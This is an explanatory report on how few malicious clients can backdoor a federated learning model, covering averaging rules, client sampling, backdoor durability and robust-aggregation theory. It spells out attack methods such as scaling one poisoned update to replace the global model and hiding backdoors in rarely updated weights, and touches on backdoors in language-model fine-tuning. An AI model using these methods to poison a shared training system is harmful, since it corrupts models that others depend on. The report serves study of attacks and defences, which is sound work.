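# How few malicious clients are needed to backdoor a federated learning model

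## Federated learning, backdoors and what "how few" can mean

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate devices or organisations hold, without collecting that data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. A Google team named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). The team had phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training and often too private to upload. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its own keyboard and to recognise "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

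The server never sees what a client trained on, which protects the data but also allows a client under an attacker's control to send back a manipulated change to the model. With enough such changes, the attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Published figures for how many clients this takes range from one in 20 to 8 in 80,000. Much of the spread comes from real differences between systems and attacks, but some comes from researchers counting different things.

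### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent and colleagues put the usual number for a phone application at 500 to 10,000, and break each round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients. This report writes N for all clients and m for the number in one round. A phone may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends those clients the current global model.
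3. Each client trains the model on its own data. Its update is the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received.
4. The server combines the updates with a fixed formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server changes the global model by the result, and the next round begins.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues introduced. It takes a mean of the updates and gives more weight to clients with more data. In the notation of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, lightly adapted:

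wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here wₜ is the global model in round t, Δ₁ is the first client's update, n₁ is the number of training examples that client holds, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and η is 1. Three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples and send updates of +0.10, +0.02 and −0.04. The weighted mean is (10 + 2 − 8) / 400 = +0.01, so the parameter moves to 0.51. The first client sent the largest update, but it had little effect because the other two diluted it. If the first client sends +4.00 instead, the mean becomes (400 + 2 − 8) / 400 = +0.985 and the parameter jumps to 1.485. Plain averaging does not cap the length of an update, so a single client can outweigh all the others. Norm clipping, a common defence, has the server shrink any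 update longer than a set bound.

"FedAvg" can refer to slightly different rules. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, points out that several backdoor papers weight all clients equally rather than by how much data they report, so a malicious client can't gain influence by overstating that amount.

Honest updates also differ from one another because the data are non-IID, meaning that their distribution varies from client to client. Each phone, for example, holds only its own user's typing. A server that rejected every unusual update would lose much of the information that federated learning is meant to collect.

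### Backdoors and other attacks

A trigger is the signal that activates a backdoor. For example, a backdoored keyboard model might behave normally except that it suggests the attacker's chosen brand after a certain phrase. Some triggers are marks that the attacker has to insert into the input, such as an odd word or a patch of pixels. Others are features that occur naturally, so the backdoor works on inputs that nobody has tampered with. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call backdoors with natural triggers semantic backdoors.

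An attack's result is measured by backdoor success rate and clean accuracy. The backdoor success rate, also called attack success rate or backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attack has to do well on both. *FAROS* (2026), a paper on a defence, counts a backdoor as successful only if the model gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs and performs indistinguishably from a model without the backdoor on clean inputs.

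Both numbers need a baseline. In an image classifier with ten equally common classes, chance alone gives a backdoor success rate of 10 percent, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues note about one attack that failed. Some triggers can also fool a clean model. Dao and colleagues tested triggers that an attacker optimises against the model, and saw success rates of up to 60 percent on the image dataset CIFAR-10 before the malicious clients had started poisoning. If 50 percent counted as success, the attack would need no malicious clients in those cases.

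Clean accuracy also has to be judged against a baseline, particularly for models that write text. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned language models to answer factual questions. Their backdoored models answered roughly 30 to 47 percent of ordinary questions correctly, depending on the question set. The questions are hard, so these scores should be compared with those of the same model without the attack.

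An untargeted attack, unlike a backdoor, only makes the model worse in general. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwriting model whose accuracy falls from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent. Avent and colleagues suggest that a backdoor may take fewer malicious clients than an untargeted attack, since the attacker wants a narrower change. So if a system withstands some share of untargeted attackers, that is weak evidence that it would withstand the same share of attackers planting a backdoor.

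The minimum number of malicious clients also depends on what the attacker controls inside each one. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the client's software then trains as prescribed. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training itself and the update that the client sends, which is how an update like the +4.00 above could arise. Poisoned data also alter the update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. It is more limited, because training as prescribed on bad data can produce only some of the updates that an attacker could write directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that model poisoning requires breaking into the device, so an attacker can do it to far fewer clients, but each of those clients can do more damage.

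*CARVY-FL* (2026), another defence paper, divides malicious clients into fake ones that an attacker injects and genuine ones that an attacker takes over. Injecting a fake client also raises N, though the change is negligible in a large system. Zhao and colleagues studied a case with no malicious clients at all. The attacker plants poisoned text in public or crowd-sourced data, and some or all of the honest clients train on it without knowing.

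### Phones and organisations

Federated systems come in two broad sizes. Cross-device systems train on phones and similar devices. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, of which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round, and they expect a given device to take part in a training task at most once. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes the population as so large and intermittently available that the server can reach it only through a sampling process it barely controls.

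Cross-silo systems connect organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues put the usual range at 2 to 100 clients, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that all of them take part in every round. A more recent interview study, *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), similarly defines cross-silo systems as small to medium networks in which each client is an organisation or a store of data.

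Avent and colleagues write that an attacker with one client may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous impact among organisations, where a single corrupt member takes part in every round.

Many experiments combine the size of a cross-silo system with the client sampling of a cross-device one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (for their image task), Dao and colleagues (for CIFAR-10) and Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, all simulated 100 clients with 10 taking part per round. With so few clients, the malicious share can only be varied in steps of 1 percent.

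### Four units for "how few"

Researchers report the attacker's strength in at least four ways: the malicious share of all clients (ε), the number of malicious clients (εN), the average number of malicious clients per round (εm), and the total number of poisoned updates that reach the server during training. A poisoned update is a manipulated update that one malicious client sends in one round.

The table converts four experimental settings into all four units. One is a 20-client setting from *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns are simple averages that assume the server picks clients at random.

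| Setting | Share of all clients | Number of malicious clients | Malicious clients per round | Poisoned updates in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues: 20 clients, all take part | 5% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Sun and colleagues: 3,383 clients, 30 per round | 3.3% | about 112 | 1 | 100 |
| Yoo and Kwak: 100 clients, 10 per round | 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues: 80,000 clients, 100 per round | 0.01% | 8 | 0.01 | 1 |

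The attacks rank differently by share of clients than by number of clients. Controlling one client in 20 requires a share 500 times as large as controlling 8 in 80,000, but seven fewer clients. The one client makes up 5 percent of every round, while the eight are absent from about 99 rounds in 100. In the table's first two rows, Sun and colleagues needed over a hundred malicious clients to get the same presence in each round that Fenaux and colleagues got from one.

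Each unit suits a different purpose. The number of malicious clients best reflects the effort an attack takes, since the attacker has to compromise or fake each one. The number per round matters for the aggregation rule, which has to handle that many malicious clients at once. The total number of poisoned updates matters because honest updates tend to wear the backdoor away between poisoned ones. Most abstracts quote the share, which is hard to interpret without N and m. Sun and colleagues consider ten million or more phones realistic for a mobile application, and 0.01 percent of ten million is 1,000 phones.

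A malicious share can even represent less than one client. Some studies use a fixed-frequency simulation, in which one malicious client takes part every 1/(εm) rounds instead of at random. Yoo and Kwak used it to test a malicious share of 0.5 percent among 100 clients, or half a client, which meant one poisoned update every 20 rounds. The percentage here describes how often the attacker takes part.

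### What a reported minimum means

Two groups that agree on the unit can still report different minima from identical results, because each has to decide what success rate is high enough. *FedGraph* (2026), a study of backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of language models, reports success rates under FedAvg of 13.27 percent with one compromised client, 15.31 percent with two and 72.63 percent with three. The minimum is therefore one client if the threshold is 10 percent and three if it is 50 percent, while the experiment does not establish a minimum for a threshold of 80 percent.

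Zhao and colleagues state that they looked for the smallest proportion of poisoned data that gave 60 percent success, searching in steps of one percentage point. In other papers, the reader often has to infer the threshold. Fenaux and colleagues list the lowest number of clients that broke each of several defences, and most of the entries have success rates close to 90 percent or above. One entry, two clients in 20, has a success rate of 55.61 percent, which would pass a 50 percent threshold but not a stricter one such as Zhao and colleagues' 60 percent.

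When success is measured can matter more than the threshold. A backdoor may appear after a poisoned update and fade over the following rounds, so the result depends on whether researchers use the last round, an average or the best round. Yoo and Kwak report success in the final round and the proportion of rounds in which success exceeded a threshold. Dao and colleagues use three measures: the mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest value in any round, and the number of rounds after the attack stops for which success stays above 50 percent. One of their CIFAR-10 tests, with the defensive aggregation rule RobustLR, would count as a failure by the mean, which was 11.3 percent, but as a complete success by the highest value, which was 100 percent. By the third measure, the backdoor lasted 97 rounds.

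Bagdasaryan and colleagues hold that an attack has succeeded if backdoor accuracy is high for even a single round, just as a software flaw is dangerous even if it works only some of the time. They add that federated models keep training after release, and that a client may start using one before training has finished. However, their own charts of repeated attacks show a mean over 100 rounds. Avent and colleagues describe a process in which phones do not use the models that pass through them during training. Engineers choose a finished model, test it and release it in stages. If a system works this way, a backdoor that appears in round 400 and is gone by round 500 harms nobody, so the final round is the better test. If clients use a model while it is still learning, the any-round standard seems fair.

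The lowest share of malicious clients reported to work also depends on which shares the researchers tested. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) covers shares of 10, 15 and 25 percent, and the attack already worked well at 10, so its true minimum could be 9 percent or 1 percent. Sun and colleagues tested 3.3 and 0.33 percent and concluded that attacks weaken once the share falls below 1 percent, though they did not test 1 percent itself.

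Most published minima are the smallest value that worked among those tested, with one attack on one system. Such a number is an upper limit on what an attacker needs in that setting, and a better attack could lower it. Failures are also specific to the experiment. When Fenaux and colleagues enter ">8" for a defence, they mean that their attacks did not break it with up to eight malicious clients in 20, and that they did not test nine.

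## Client sampling: from a share of clients to a number of poisoned updates

A malicious client can affect the model only in rounds when the server picks it, which happens rarely in a large system. The number of attempts an attacker gets therefore depends on the share of clients that are malicious, how many clients the server picks per round, and how long training runs.

### Counting the attempts

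Suppose that in each round the server picks m of the N clients at random, and that the attacker controls εN of them. As Sun and colleagues point out, the number of malicious clients in a round then follows a hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the number of aces in a hand of cards. The chance of exactly k malicious clients is

P(k) = C(εN, k) · C(N − εN, m − k) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The mean of this distribution is εm. When εm is well below 1, almost every round has either one malicious client or none. A malicious client therefore turns up about once every 1/(εm) rounds, and T rounds of training yield about εmT poisoned updates.

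If an attacker controls 100 of a million devices and the server picks 100 devices per round, ε is 0.0001 and εm is 0.01. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious device is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or just under 1 percent, and the attacker can expect 10 poisoned updates in 1,000 rounds. Because this number is so small, it can vary considerably by chance. In about 6 percent of such runs, the attacker would get fewer than 5 or more than 16. About 90 of the attacker's 100 devices would never take part over the 1,000 rounds.

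The expected number of poisoned updates also equals the number of malicious clients times mT/N. If the population grows tenfold while m and T stay the same, each malicious device contributes a tenth as many poisoned updates on average. Sun and colleagues consider 100 to 1,000 phones per round realistic for a population of ten million. To get an average of 10 poisoned updates in 1,000 rounds, an attacker would need 1,000 devices if the server picks 100 per round, or 100 devices if it picks 1,000.

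Picking more clients (a larger m) gives the attacker more attempts but dilutes each one. How much the dilution weakens an attack depends on its type. Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled up their poisoned updates to offset the averaging, and their result did not depend on m. Plain data poisoning, which leaves updates at their ordinary size, became much weaker as m rose.

Real servers draw unevenly from their clients. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, note that sampling occurs even if the server doesn't do it deliberately, because some devices are offline at any given time. The ε in the formulas should therefore be the malicious share of the available devices. If honest phones were available a tenth of the time and the attacker's devices were always available, 100 malicious devices would be selected about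 as often as 1,000 honest phones. But if each phone takes part at most once, as Avent and colleagues expect, the attacker needs at least one device for every poisoned update.

### Random sampling and fixed-frequency simulation

Sun and colleagues compared random client sampling with attacks at a fixed frequency on handwritten digits. They tested malicious shares of 3.3 and 0.33 percent, which correspond on the fixed schedule to an attack every round and every tenth round, respectively. The results were similar, though the attacks were slightly more effective on the fixed schedule. They used the fixed schedule for their remaining experiments, partly to give the attacker an extra advantage and partly because it makes the effect of each attack easier to see.

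The arithmetic suggests why a fixed schedule might help. At 3.3 percent, random sampling gives an average of one malicious client per round, but more than a third of rounds have none and others have two or more. When a round included several malicious clients, Sun and colleagues had them split a single update, so the extra clients added little. At 0.33 percent, random sampling picks a malicious client once every ten rounds on average, but about 4 percent of gaps exceed 30 rounds, whereas a fixed schedule never leaves a gap of more than ten. The fixed schedule also makes the attack look stronger in results from the final round, because the latest poisoned update is then four or five rounds old on average, compared with about nine under random sampling.

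A fixed schedule allows shares below one client and, as Yoo and Kwak point out, makes results vary less between runs. They justify it by assuming that no round has more than one malicious client and that malicious clients are a small part of N. Rounds are then nearly independent, and the number of rounds until a malicious client is sampled follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/(εm).

Yoo and Kwak's 0.1 percent setting amounts to a tenth of a client in their 100-client system. The server picks 10 clients per round, so the schedule has one poisoned update every 100 rounds, or two in a run of 200. An attacker in a real 100-client system could not be that weak, because even one malicious client would send about 20 updates in 200 rounds. The setting is better read as a test of two poisoned updates, or as a stand-in for a larger system. Yoo and Kwak also mention that an older attack they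 used for comparison did worse under random sampling.

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) tested one malicious client in 1,000, or 0.1 percent, with 10 clients picked at random per round. The formula gives an expected 10 poisoned updates over the 1,000 rounds of the attack, and the malicious client took part around 15 times. Each time, the backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 images rose a little, then fell back while only honest clients trained. By the end, it had reached 79 to 97 percent for three backdoors. So 0.1 percent can be enough under random sampling, at least on this image task, if the attacker has 1,000 rounds and the backdoor fades slowly.

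### Forgetting between poisoned updates

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains why honest updates gradually remove a backdoor, using the example of a backdoor that consists of one changed weight. If honest training also uses that weight, any later round may reverse the change, so the chance that the backdoor survives shrinks with every round. Honest updates make most of their changes in a small number of weights, so a backdoor in other weights lasts longer.

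Zhang and colleagues normally define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its accuracy stays above 50 percent after the attacker leaves. In a word-prediction test, an ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50 percent after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. A backdoor placed in weights that rarely change stayed above 50 percent for 67 rounds. The server used norm clipping in all of their experiments.

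Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier tried the smallest possible attack, with one malicious client in one round. Their single-shot experiment ran for five rounds before the attack and 95 after it. The client scaled its update so that, after averaging, the attacker's model replaced the global one. The backdoor success rate immediately rose to almost 100 percent and then gradually declined, while clean accuracy did not suffer. Data poisoning alone failed to plant a backdoor in the same test.

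The speed of the decline depended on how much the backdoor overlapped with honest clients' data. Word-prediction backdoors with common phrases as triggers tended to fade sooner, though even a fairly poor one worked for more than 20 rounds. The success rate of image backdoors dropped after the attack and then rose again without further poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think that honest updates first moved the model out of the small region where the backdoor worked, and that later training brought it back to a similar solution.

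Whether a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is inserted. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those from after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, honest clients are learning the same common patterns, so their updates add up to large changes. Later updates reflect each client's peculiarities and mostly cancel out. The attacker cannot choose when the server picks a malicious client, so some attempts come too early to be useful. If only the last 200 of 1,000 rounds counted in the million-device example, the attacker could expect two useful updates and would have a 13 percent chance of getting none.

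A simple model connects durability to the malicious share. Suppose that every poisoned update restores the backdoor fully and that it then works for L rounds. In any given round, the backdoor works if a malicious client took part in at least one of the last L rounds, which has a probability of about

1 − (1 − εm)ᴸ

With εm at 0.01, as in the million-device example, a backdoor that lasts 11 rounds works about 10 percent of the time, one that lasts 67 rounds works about half the time, and one that lasts 900 rounds works almost always. For the backdoor to work half the time, the attacker needs an εm of roughly 0.7/L, so doubling the lifespan halves the share of malicious clients required. Real attacks follow this pattern less exactly, because a weak update may restore the backdoor only partly and several may build on one another, as in Neves's experiment.

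Forgetting also makes it risky to treat a share of updates as a share of clients. Zhang and colleagues describe their weakest attacker as poisoning about 0.2 percent of the system, because 40 of about 22,000 updates were malicious. Those 40 updates appear to have come in consecutive rounds. If each round sampled 10 clients, an attacker with 0.2 percent of the clients would be sampled only once every 50 rounds on average. By then, the ordinary backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' word-prediction test would have vanished.

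### How long recent backdoors last

Backdoors from more recent attacks have lasted much longer. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients, still picked at random by the server, could attack during a window of 100 rounds. Its backdoor stayed above 90 percent for more than 900 rounds afterwards, while all but one of the older attacks in the comparison faded rapidly. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reports a similar test on CIFAR-10, with a defence running on the server. The attacker had four times as many rounds to embed the backdoor as in *SPA*, and after the malicious clients were removed after round 400, the backdoor held for over 1,000 further rounds.

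Neves's results are more useful for low shares of malicious clients, because he sampled clients at random and measured how much of the backdoor remained after the attack. The attacker controlled 1 percent of the clients for 300 rounds, and the server used plain averaging. The formula predicts 30 poisoned updates, which matches Neves's report that malicious clients took part in roughly 30 rounds. The table gives backdoor success rates in percent for four of his eight tests.

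| Backdoor | Highest | 100 rounds later | 300 rounds later | 600 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rare images of one class | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images of one class | 92.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 33.3 |
| Handwritten digits in an unusual style | 83.0 | 45.4 | 27.4 | 24.0 |
| Next-word prediction | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same attack, with about the same number of poisoned updates, left a backdoor that was nearly intact after 600 rounds in one case and disappeared within 100 in another. The backdoor on ordinary images faded faster than the one on rare images because honest clients had correctly labelled images of the same class and kept correcting the model. More poisoning slowed the fading only somewhat. When one malicious client took part in all 300 rounds, the digit backdoor was at 50.8 percent after 600 rounds instead of 24.0 percent, and the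 word-prediction backdoor still disappeared, but more slowly.

It is less clear whether spreading out the poisoned updates makes a backdoor more durable. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot incidents in surveillance video. Four organisations, one of them malicious, took part in every round. They compared intermittent with continuous poisoning. Under FedAvg, the intermittent attack's success rate peaked lower, at 56.7 percent against 77.1 percent, but was above 25 percent in an average of 336 rounds after the attack. Kaur and colleagues conclude that gradual poisoning embeds a backdoor that better resists dilution.

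The paper's own figures give that conclusion only weak support. The continuous attack was above 25 percent for about 301 rounds, which is not very different from the intermittent attack. Under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps clients' models closer to the global one, the continuous attack took longer to settle below 25 percent. The choice of threshold matters even more, since under FedAvg the intermittent backdoor stayed above 50 percent for two or three rounds and the continuous one for five to ten. A detector without a backdoor also misses some incidents, so part of a 25 percent "success rate" may be ordinary error.

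Two 2026 papers measured how language models trained centrally forget backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuning on honest data cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to 40 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49 percent in one with 3 billion. Subsequent reinforcement learning on honest tasks did not reduce it further, leaving the rates at 44 and 55 percent. In another version of the test, the rate in the larger model rose from 51 to 70 percent during reinforcement learning. Honest training can evidently stop weakening a backdoor well before removing it, and can even strengthen it.

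*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that LoRA fine-tuning removed less of a backdoor than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a small set of additional ones. The result would matter for a federated system that starts from a backdoored model and has its clients train with LoRA. It is less relevant to malicious clients who join during training, because their backdoor would sit in the additional weights, which honest clients continue to change.

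### Rounds with a malicious majority

Sampling also affects defences, because many alternatives to averaging, such as taking the median, rely on honest clients outnumbering malicious ones. Fenaux and colleagues state the usual assumption as at most (n − 1)/2 of n clients, rounded down, being malicious. When every client takes part, as in their experiments, this condition holds in all rounds or in none. But an attacker with far less than half of the clients can still, by chance, control half of those the server samples for a round.

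For a large population, the binomial distribution approximates this chance well:

P(at least half malicious) ≈ the sum of C(m, k) · εᵏ · (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ over all k from m/2 to m

With ε at 20 percent and 10 clients per round, the chance that malicious clients make up at least half of a round is 3.3 percent, or about 16 rounds in 500. (In a system of only 100 clients, the exact hypergeometric figure is 2.5 percent.) The chance falls steeply with the malicious share, to 0.16 percent when ε is 10 percent and about one in 40 million when ε is 1 percent. It also falls as rounds get larger, to about one in 4,300 with 30 clients per round and ε at 20 percent.

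Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients the server should pick to avoid such rounds. They begin with a server that picks one client at a time. Any malicious client then controls its round completely, and the chance of getting through T rounds without one is (1 − ε)ᵀ. With 1 percent malicious clients and 500 rounds, that is less than 1 percent. For the general case they prove that honest clients form a majority in all T rounds, with probability at least p, if the server picks at least this many clients:

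m = ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D, rounded up, plus 2

D measures how far the malicious share, ε, is from one half. The paper's expression for D simplifies to ½ · ln(1 / (4ε(1 − ε))), which is zero when ε is one half and grows as ε shrinks. For 500 rounds and a 99 percent guarantee, the server needs 57 clients per round if 20 percent of all clients are malicious, 26 if 10 percent are, and 10 if 1 percent are.

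The formula is conservative. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier for 500 rounds with 30 malicious clients among 150, using a robust aggregation rule. Training failed when the server picked fewer than 30 clients per round, which is about half the number the formula gives. They also found diminishing returns from picking more clients per round. With 1,000 clients, 20 percent of them malicious, picking about 200 per round is enough to bring the theoretical error down to the best achievable order.

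Those attackers were trying to stop the model from learning. For an attacker who wants a backdoor, a round with a malicious majority is a chance to get a poisoned update past the aggregation rule, after which honest clients' updates start to weaken the backdoor. If 20 percent of clients are malicious and each round samples 10 clients, such a round happens about once every 30 rounds. That is often enough to maintain a backdoor that lasts about 67 rounds, as one did in Zhang and colleagues' test. An attacker with 1 percent of the clients will practically never get a majority and has to get past the rule without one.

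## What theory says about the smallest sufficient number

Client sampling determines how many poisoned updates reach the server, but the effect of each one depends on the aggregation rule. Under plain averaging, a single poisoned update can be enough to backdoor the model.

### Dilution, and how one client can undo it

With m equally weighted clients in a round and a server learning rate of 1, federated averaging changes the model by

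(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m

When the server averages m updates, an update of ordinary length contributes only about 1/m of the result, so an attacker who only poisons data tends to need many clients.

But an update can have any length. Let U be the change that the attacker wants, and let the first client be malicious. It sends

Δ₁ = mU − (Δ₂ + Δ₃ + … + Δₘ)

A malicious client can submit an update that cancels the honest ones in the mean, leaving only U, the update the attacker wants. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this attack works against any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, so weighting clients by the size of their data does not prevent it. Plain averaging therefore has no minimum share of malicious clients above zero. One among ten million is enough in principle, provided that the server picks it once.

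The formula requires the attacker to know the honest updates, but a rough guess often works. Suppose there are ten clients, the attacker wants to lower a single parameter by 0.30, and the nine honest updates add up to +0.09. An attacker who knows this sends −3.09 and lowers the parameter by exactly 0.30. One who ignores the honest updates sends −3.00 and lowers it by 0.291. Ignoring them works well here because they are small, which is typical late in training. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) states that this kind of attack requires a nearly converged model and an attacker who knows a few facts about the system, such as the number of clients and the amount of data.

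Limiting the length of updates, as in norm clipping, creates a minimum share of malicious clients that the attacker needs. If no update can be longer than C, then P poisoned updates can move the model by at most PC/m in total. Since T rounds of random sampling yield about εmT poisoned updates, the attacker can expect to move the model by at most εTC, regardless of the number of clients per round. The minimum share depends on how far the attacker has to move the model and how strongly honest clients pull it back, and the averaging formula gives neither of these.

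### What robust rules guarantee

Robust aggregation rules replace the mean with something less sensitive to outliers. Blanchard and colleagues first considered a rule in which the server adopts the update closest to all the others. Two colluding clients can defeat this rule. One sends an extreme update that shifts the centre of the set, and the other sends an update at the shifted centre, which the server then picks.

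Their solution, Krum, ignores distant updates. If f of the n updates in a round may be malicious, Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the one with the lowest score. The guarantee requires

2f + 2 < n

which allows 3 malicious updates among 10, 8 among 20 and 48 among 100.

The proof also requires honest clients' updates to be similar. Each client estimates the gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest, from a sample of data. For n = 20, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than 6.5 times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate if one update is malicious, and more than 28 times as long if eight are. Larger samples reduce this error. But the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best state, so the condition is harder to meet late in training, when backdoors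 also tend to last longer. The proof also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so it does not cover non-IID data.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) relaxes the first condition to f < n/2 for a variant of Krum. The variant's output can still differ from the mean of the honest updates, by up to a multiple of the largest distance between any two honest updates. With 20 updates, that multiple is about 2 if one update is malicious and 3.3 if nine are.

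When clients' data differ, even one half is too high a limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the disagreement among honest clients with two numbers. G is the part that remains even when their average gradient is zero, and B is the rate at which the disagreement grows with that gradient. No algorithm can guarantee a good model once the malicious share reaches

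1 / (2 + B²)

This fraction is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1 and one sixth if B is 2. The proof uses two equally large groups of clients whose updates favor different models, while the other clients' updates favor a model only weakly. Either group could be the malicious one, and the server cannot tell which, so any model it chooses will be wrong in one of the two cases.

Allouah and colleagues show that some error is unavoidable even below the limit, and that it is proportional to G² · f / (n − (2 + B²)f). With 100 clients and B = 1, the factor multiplying G² is 1/97 for one malicious client, 1/7 for ten and 3 for thirty. Going from ten malicious clients to thirty therefore multiplies the unavoidable error by 21.

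These conditions all concern convergence, meaning that training still produces a model that performs well on honest clients' data. A backdoored model can also perform well on that data. Fenaux and colleagues argue that any rule that lets the model learn must accept updates close enough to the honest ones, and that a poisoned update can be that close. Their attacks broke 13 defences, including Krum, with at most four malicious clients in 20, half the number that Krum's condition allows. The condition therefore doesn't set a lower limit on the number of malicious clients a backdoor needs.

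### A minimum based on how much honest updates scatter

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, derived a minimum for the attacker directly. In their attack, the attacker trains a backdoored model beforehand, and every compromised client then pulls the global model towards it. These updates all point the same way, while honest updates from non-IID data scatter and partly cancel. The more they scatter, the fewer compromised clients the attacker should need. Their Theorem 1 states:

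|C| ≥ N · (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

- |C| is the number of compromised clients and N the number of all clients.
- μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angles between honest clients' updates and the combined malicious update.
- a and b are the ends of the range from which each compromised client draws a random factor. It multiplies its update by this factor to make the attack harder to recognise.

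The proof assumes that the angles follow a normal distribution and that all updates reach the same maximum length before the random factor applies. It also assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which honest clients' updates oppose the attack. At an angle of zero, an honest client's update directly opposes the attack, and at a right angle it does not oppose it at all.

In the proof, a compromised client pulls towards the attacker's model with an average strength of (a + b)/2. An honest client at angle β pulls back with strength cos β, which the proof approximates as 1 − β²/2, or 1 − (μ² + σ²)/2 on average. The attacker wins the round if the compromised clients' total pull is at least as large as the honest clients', and rearranging that condition gives the theorem.

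For example, suppose a = 0.9 and b = 1, the range in Lai and colleagues' experiments, and σ is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). If the mean angle is 75 degrees (1.309 radians), then μ² + σ² is 1.723 and the minimum share is 0.277 / 2.177, or 12.7 percent, which is 712 clients in a system of 5,600. The table repeats the calculation for other angles, and its last column uses the exact average of the cosine instead of the approximation.

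| Mean angle | Minimum share by the theorem | Minimum share with the exact cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| 60° | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| 75° | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| 80° | 2.1% | 15.4% |
| 85° | 0% | 8.4% |

The approximation is good for small angles but poor for the large ones at which the theorem gives a low minimum. The minimum reaches zero at about 81 degrees in the theorem's formula. With the exact cosine, it reaches zero only at 90 degrees, and a minimum of 1 percent requires a mean angle of more than 89 degrees. Scatter does help the attacker, as the theorem states, but the theorem's lowest values come largely from the approximation.

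Lai and colleagues also define success narrowly, as the global model moving closer to the attacker's model in one round. That step may not create a working backdoor, and honest clients may reverse it in the next round. A backdoor may still appear without the compromised clients succeeding in any particular round, if honest clients' updates do little to oppose the changes it needs. The formula therefore gives neither a sufficient number of clients for a working backdoor nor a strict minimum.

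Their experiments used far smaller shares than most of those in the table. In the best-known result, compromising 0.5 percent of clients backdoored 15 percent of the honest ones with a success rate above 70 percent, despite robust training methods. One of the two datasets contained tweets to be classified by sentiment, spread over 5,600 clients, so 0.5 percent was 28 clients. The server picked 1 percent of clients per round, so about three rounds in four would have included no compromised client, and the theorem's condition could not have held in those rounds. The attack must have worked by accumulating progress over many rounds.

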